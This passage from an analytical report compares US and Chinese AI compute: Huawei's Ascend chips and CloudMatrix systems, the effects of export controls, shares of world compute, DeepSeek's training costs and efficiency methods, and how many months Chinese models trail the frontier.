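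Data centre buildings are also cheaper in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data centre costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. The saving is $4 million per megawatt, about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per megawatt of a US site including chips. ChinaTalk considers hardware the biggest US advantage.

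Ample electricity is more useful for avoiding the delays that have led US developers to install gas turbines. A Chinese developer has less reason to wait for power, but Horinger's first building still took 20 months from the start of land clearing. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took less than eight months, but a building already existed there.

National figures also suggest that power and buildings are not what limits China's AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecasts that China will have over 24 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026, compared with 56 GW in the United States. That is a US lead of 2.3 to one, much smaller than its lead of about seven to one in AI compute.

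This could change if China solves its chip problem while the United States is still short of power plants. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, since it might have its own extreme ultraviolet machines by then. Epoch AI does not expect those machines before 2030 either, so the two disagree mainly about what happens after that.

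### Linking hundreds or thousands of Ascends

Huawei competes with Nvidia's faster chips mainly by connecting more of its own. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the system performs 300×10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, almost double Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. Each Ascend is a third as fast as a Blackwell, but the system has five times as many chips. SemiAnalysis considers Huawei's method of connecting chips arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's.

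The system costs about $8 million, according to ChinaTalk. At Horinger's average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, its 384 chips would draw about 580 kilowatts, while a group of 72 chips at Colossus 2 draws about 155 kilowatts. Huawei's system thus needs nearly four times the power for almost twice the speed, which makes sense in a country where electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce.

Huawei plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system with 8,192 chips, by the end of 2026 and a system with 15,488 chips a year later. Huawei can't give every pair of chips in systems this large a full-speed connection, so data travelling between distant racks has to share links. Software can reduce the problem by keeping most communication between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

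One sign that it can work is the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether this is technically plausible. If the accelerators were as fast as 910Cs, they would need more than a year at 40% utilisation to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

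Linking chips does not increase their supply. Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill about 180 of the 8,192-chip systems. On McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei could build about 600 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks.

The same limit applies to very large sites. VNET plans to expand its Ulanqab campus, whose chips may belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 700 MW of IT power and 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. If all the new chips were 910Cs, VNET's customer would need about 350,000 of them, four-fifths of the number Huawei can make in 2026.

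The Chinese AI developer Z.ai reportedly has a one-gigawatt site, which would be far larger than any of these. If the full gigawatt were IT power, the site could run about 660,000 chips like Horinger's, equivalent to 476,000 H100s, or a third of the late-November figure for Colossus 2. Chinese developers may have to wait years for enough chips to use their sites' full power capacity.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

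Critics argue that export controls have forced China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. Huawei's Eric Xu made much the same point at a company conference in 2025, saying that the controls meant Huawei had to create a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts now expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of it. Huawei also has competition at home. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) describes results from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, in which its new Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on measures the company selected.

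Software may benefit most, as Nvidia has argued. Huawei's CANN programming tools are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers' work with CANN could make Huawei's Ascend chips improve faster than their specifications suggest. But it finds that this process has only begun and that these developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

The controls also push Huawei towards techniques they do not cover. LogicFolding requires bonding one layer of circuits to another, and China can still buy most of the equipment for this. At Besi, a leading maker of such machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

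But more customers do not help Huawei much now, because it already has more than it can supply. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand within China exceeded its output (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The controls that gave Huawei a protected market also keep it from using TSMC's factories, the best lithography machines and foreign HBM. Those losses almost certainly outweigh the gains over a few years, but this is much less certain over ten or fifteen years, since China would keep the skills and factories it is building now.

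### US and Chinese shares of world compute

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to give the best recent estimate, that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip has little more than half the compute of the average chip worldwide.

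An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, for May 2025, put the US share of global AI cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The two estimates use different methods, so the later, lower figure for China does not prove that its share has fallen.

Chinese officials use a broader measure that gives a smaller gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the US share at 46%, and expects China's share to reach 30% by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Such totals usually include ordinary servers. If his do, they are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model.

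Customs records show where a chip was delivered, so they probably miss chips that smugglers later took to China. They also leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the Institute for Progress expects to reach about one million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the world's total triples during 2026 to about 48 million, renting would raise the share that Chinese companies can use from about 10% to 12%.

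## DeepSeek: building models with less compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer founded in 2023, trains models that come close to the best American ones with far less compute. Training its largest model, V4-Pro, took roughly 2% as many operations as training Grok 4. In 2026 the company estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that Chinese AI was six to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacked compute.

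DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on Nvidia chips. By December 2026 it was also using Huawei's Ascend 950 chip to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, for users.

### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so training would have taken about 57 days using the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training would have cost $5.576 million.

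That figure covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It is also an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, since DeepSeek used its own cluster. At $30,000 a chip, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million to buy.

DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The model tries many questions with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that lead to correct answers. The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a US mathematics competition.

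This stage was cheap. Another version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1. With another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data, the total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same rental price. That total excludes the training of V3, on which R1 was built, and preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

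### How the models save computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts. A router scores these experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while a shared expert processes every token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. It would have taken about 18 times as many if every parameter had been active.

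If the router sent most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding the others would sit mostly idle. DeepSeek therefore lowers an expert's score slightly whenever it gets too many tokens, and raises it when it gets too few. The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the chips must still hold every expert. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can hold. Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and the H800's slow links delay them. DeepSeek's software avoids most of the waiting by sending some data while the chips work on the rest.

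V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits can express few distinct values, so rounding errors could ruin the training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how DeepSeek limits these errors. Each small group of numbers has its own scale, so one very large number doesn't force the rest of the layer towards zero. The chips add up intermediate results in 32-bit form, and the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, keep their original precision.

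The third saving matters mainly when the model is serving users. To write each new token, a model uses two sets of numbers stored for every earlier token. The keys help it find relevant passages, and the values carry their content. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read it again for every new token. V3 stores one short list of numbers per token and derives the keys and values from it. That shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the same memory can hold up to about 15 times as much text.

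DeepSeek's V4 models compress the cache further by merging neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers then read only the most relevant entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and read every entry. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Short chats benefit much less because their caches are already small.

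### V4: which chips trained it and which serve it

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. DeepSeek trained both on more than twice as many tokens as V3.

It is not clear which chips trained DeepSeek's V4 models. Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of the training, which could mean pre-training or post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, and thousands of chips must exchange corrections at every step. In post-training, developers refine the pre-trained model, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. Ascends are better suited to post-training because generating answers is the same work as serving users. Tech Buzz China concludes that there is not enough evidence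 to establish that Ascends pre-trained V4, and that DeepSeek still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

The Shenzhen government says a Huawei-led team post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Pre-training the model would be much harder, and Chinese chipmakers are still struggling with training, according to Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

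There is much better evidence that Ascends serve DeepSeek's users. The company published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them and said Ascend 950s were already handling substantial traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 tokens. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second. Those are good speeds, but the wait was short largely because DeepSeek had cached its processing of most of the incoming text from earlier requests. The 277 milliseconds is therefore a poor measure of how fast an Ascend reads new text.

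The same software runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek can use whichever chips it can get. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. They argue that the two companies need each other, since DeepSeek can't buy enough compute and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove that its chips work.

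### What Liang reportedly told investors

Liang answered investors' questions at a private meeting in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) warns that software transcribed and edited the recording, and that names and numbers might be wrong. DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, but an institution that invested in the company told reporters it was genuine (李 and 温, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). People familiar with the matter said DeepSeek paused its next funding round partly because the posts frustrated Liang (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026). The transcript is probably authentic, though any single figure in it could be a transcription error.

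Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had compute equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, DeepSeek developed V4 with considerably less compute than that. He also spoke of doing the job with a twentieth of America's compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). That understates the gap with the largest US developers, because at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 85 times the compute that Liang reported for DeepSeek.

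He said DeepSeek did not have the resources to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, which he thought used about 800 billion parameters for each token. His own figures make this believable. Training such a model on as many tokens as V4-Pro was trained on would take about 1.6×10²⁶ operations. On 20,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers, that would take about four months at 40% utilisation, or nine months at the roughly 17% that V3's pre-training achieved. The run would use all of DeepSeek's chips, leaving none for experiments or users.

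Liang said that training alone would require 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. At Epoch AI's US rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a site for 50,000 GB300s would cost around $4 billion. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in the funding round that closed in June, so it could pay for the site but would have much less left for everything else. It would also need a US licence for the Nvidia chips, which officials would normally refuse.

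His Huawei figure assumes that four Ascends can replace one Nvidia chip. Tech Buzz China finds this reasonable for serving users, where a GB300 does about three times the work of an Ascend 950DT. For training, it estimates that replacing one Nvidia chip takes eight to ten Ascends. At that ratio, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, more than all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

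Liang expected to use a Huawei Ascend chip for at most three years, compared with five for an Nvidia chip, because after three years the Ascend would waste too much electricity. Even in a country with plenty of power, an inefficient chip costs more because its owner has to replace it sooner.

### Training large models on Chinese chips

Few Chinese developers have trained large language models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 used Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which the speech-technology company iFlytek released in January 2024.

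Meituan's claimed run on 50,000 Chinese accelerators is a much larger attempt. It produced LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Tech Buzz China worked out what that would involve:

- The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 10²⁵ operations.
- Meituan said each accelerator had less memory than an H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B or something similar.
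- Huawei has reported using about 30% of its chips' peak speed in a well-tuned run on some 6,000 Ascends. At that rate, and allowing for failures and restarts, LongCat would take about 33 days.

The claim is therefore plausible. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips. But it has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed, so outsiders can't tell how efficient the run was.

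The table compares LongCat with DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Each compute total is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, which leaves out post-training and some other work. Moonshot has not published K3's token count, so the table uses LongCat's.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of Grok 4's |
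|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ | 1.9% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0×10²⁵ | 2.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2×10²⁵ | 4.4% |

Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run like K3's in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on failures and utilisation. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. A developer would also need chips for experiments, so it would need a large cluster for most of a year. Chinese chips can therefore support training on this scale, but only with a lot of time and hardware.

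### How many months behind?

V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded from this that it was three to six months behind the frontier. The release dates fit that estimate, since Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, four to five months before the V4 preview.

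The lag looks a little longer on agent tasks. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. That puts it five to seven months behind. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests.

At the meeting, Liang gave less flattering estimates of six to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and, as a simplification, two years. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives his range as six to 18 months. Liang was raising money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, just as the company had a reason to present V4 well. Neither estimate comes from an outside evaluator. A lag of six months to a year seems a fair reading of the two for spring 2026, and both sides have released better models since.

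DeepSeek's own comparisons show no clear change in its lag behind US models since the end of 2024. It described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had first appeared six to seven months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had updated those models by then, so the true lag may have been shorter.

Outside tests place LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, although training it took about as many operations as training V4-Pro. Developers with similar compute can evidently get quite different results.

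### Why a fiftieth of the compute doesn't mean years of delay

If the frontier's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, a developer with a fiftieth of it is 2.8 years behind in computing power. DeepSeek's models are much less than 2.8 years behind the frontier, so something other than computing power must make up most of the difference.

DeepSeek's efficiency can help narrow the gap with its competitors only while its methods are better than theirs, and it publishes those methods, so competitors can use them. If everyone halves the computation a model needs, the developer with 50 times the chips can still train a much larger one. Liang argued that commercial companies have little reason to make their models efficient, because cheaper models bring in less money. That is hard to believe of Anthropic, which rents capacity from SpaceX and could use any computation it saved to train larger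 models or serve more customers.

Following other developers also saves compute, because a follower can read published research and skip many of the experiments that failed. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek had evidence that the approach was worth its scarce chips. A follower can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Guo and colleagues used it to pass R1's reasoning skills on to much smaller models. Distillation also works with a competitor's answers, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models this way. It is unclear how much that contributed to V4. These advantages help a developer stay close to the frontier but are little help in overtaking the leader, because they depend on another developer having done the work first.

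Post-training can also improve a model without a larger pre-training run. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash without changing its size or design. The company says the new version substantially outperforms the V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent tests, even though V4-Pro needed almost four times as many operations to pre-train. Much post-training work suits Huawei's Ascend chips, so this is where they could soonest help improve DeepSeek's models.

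The compute shortage still limits research. Liang said DeepSeek had seen no limit to the gains from larger models but had run out of compute. Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments, which he blamed for any difference between Chinese and American researchers. He also described a data shortage that more chips would not fix. US companies started earlier on collecting high-quality examples labelled by experts, according to The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation. Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on this and expected China to solve most of the problem within a year. If he is right, some of the gap comes from a late start and would shrink even without better chips.

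DeepSeek can probably serve its users for now. Liang reportedly said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that these could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4-Flash, compared with demand of 3–10 trillion from paying customers. If every request went to V4-Pro, the chips could process only 3.1–4.8 trillion.

A model the size of the largest American ones, with 800 billion active parameters, would need about 60 times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Flash. If capacity fell in proportion, the 16,000 Ascends could process fewer than 0.3 trillion tokens a day, less than a tenth of the low estimate of demand. DeepSeek would need many more chips to offer such a model widely, even if it had enough to train one.
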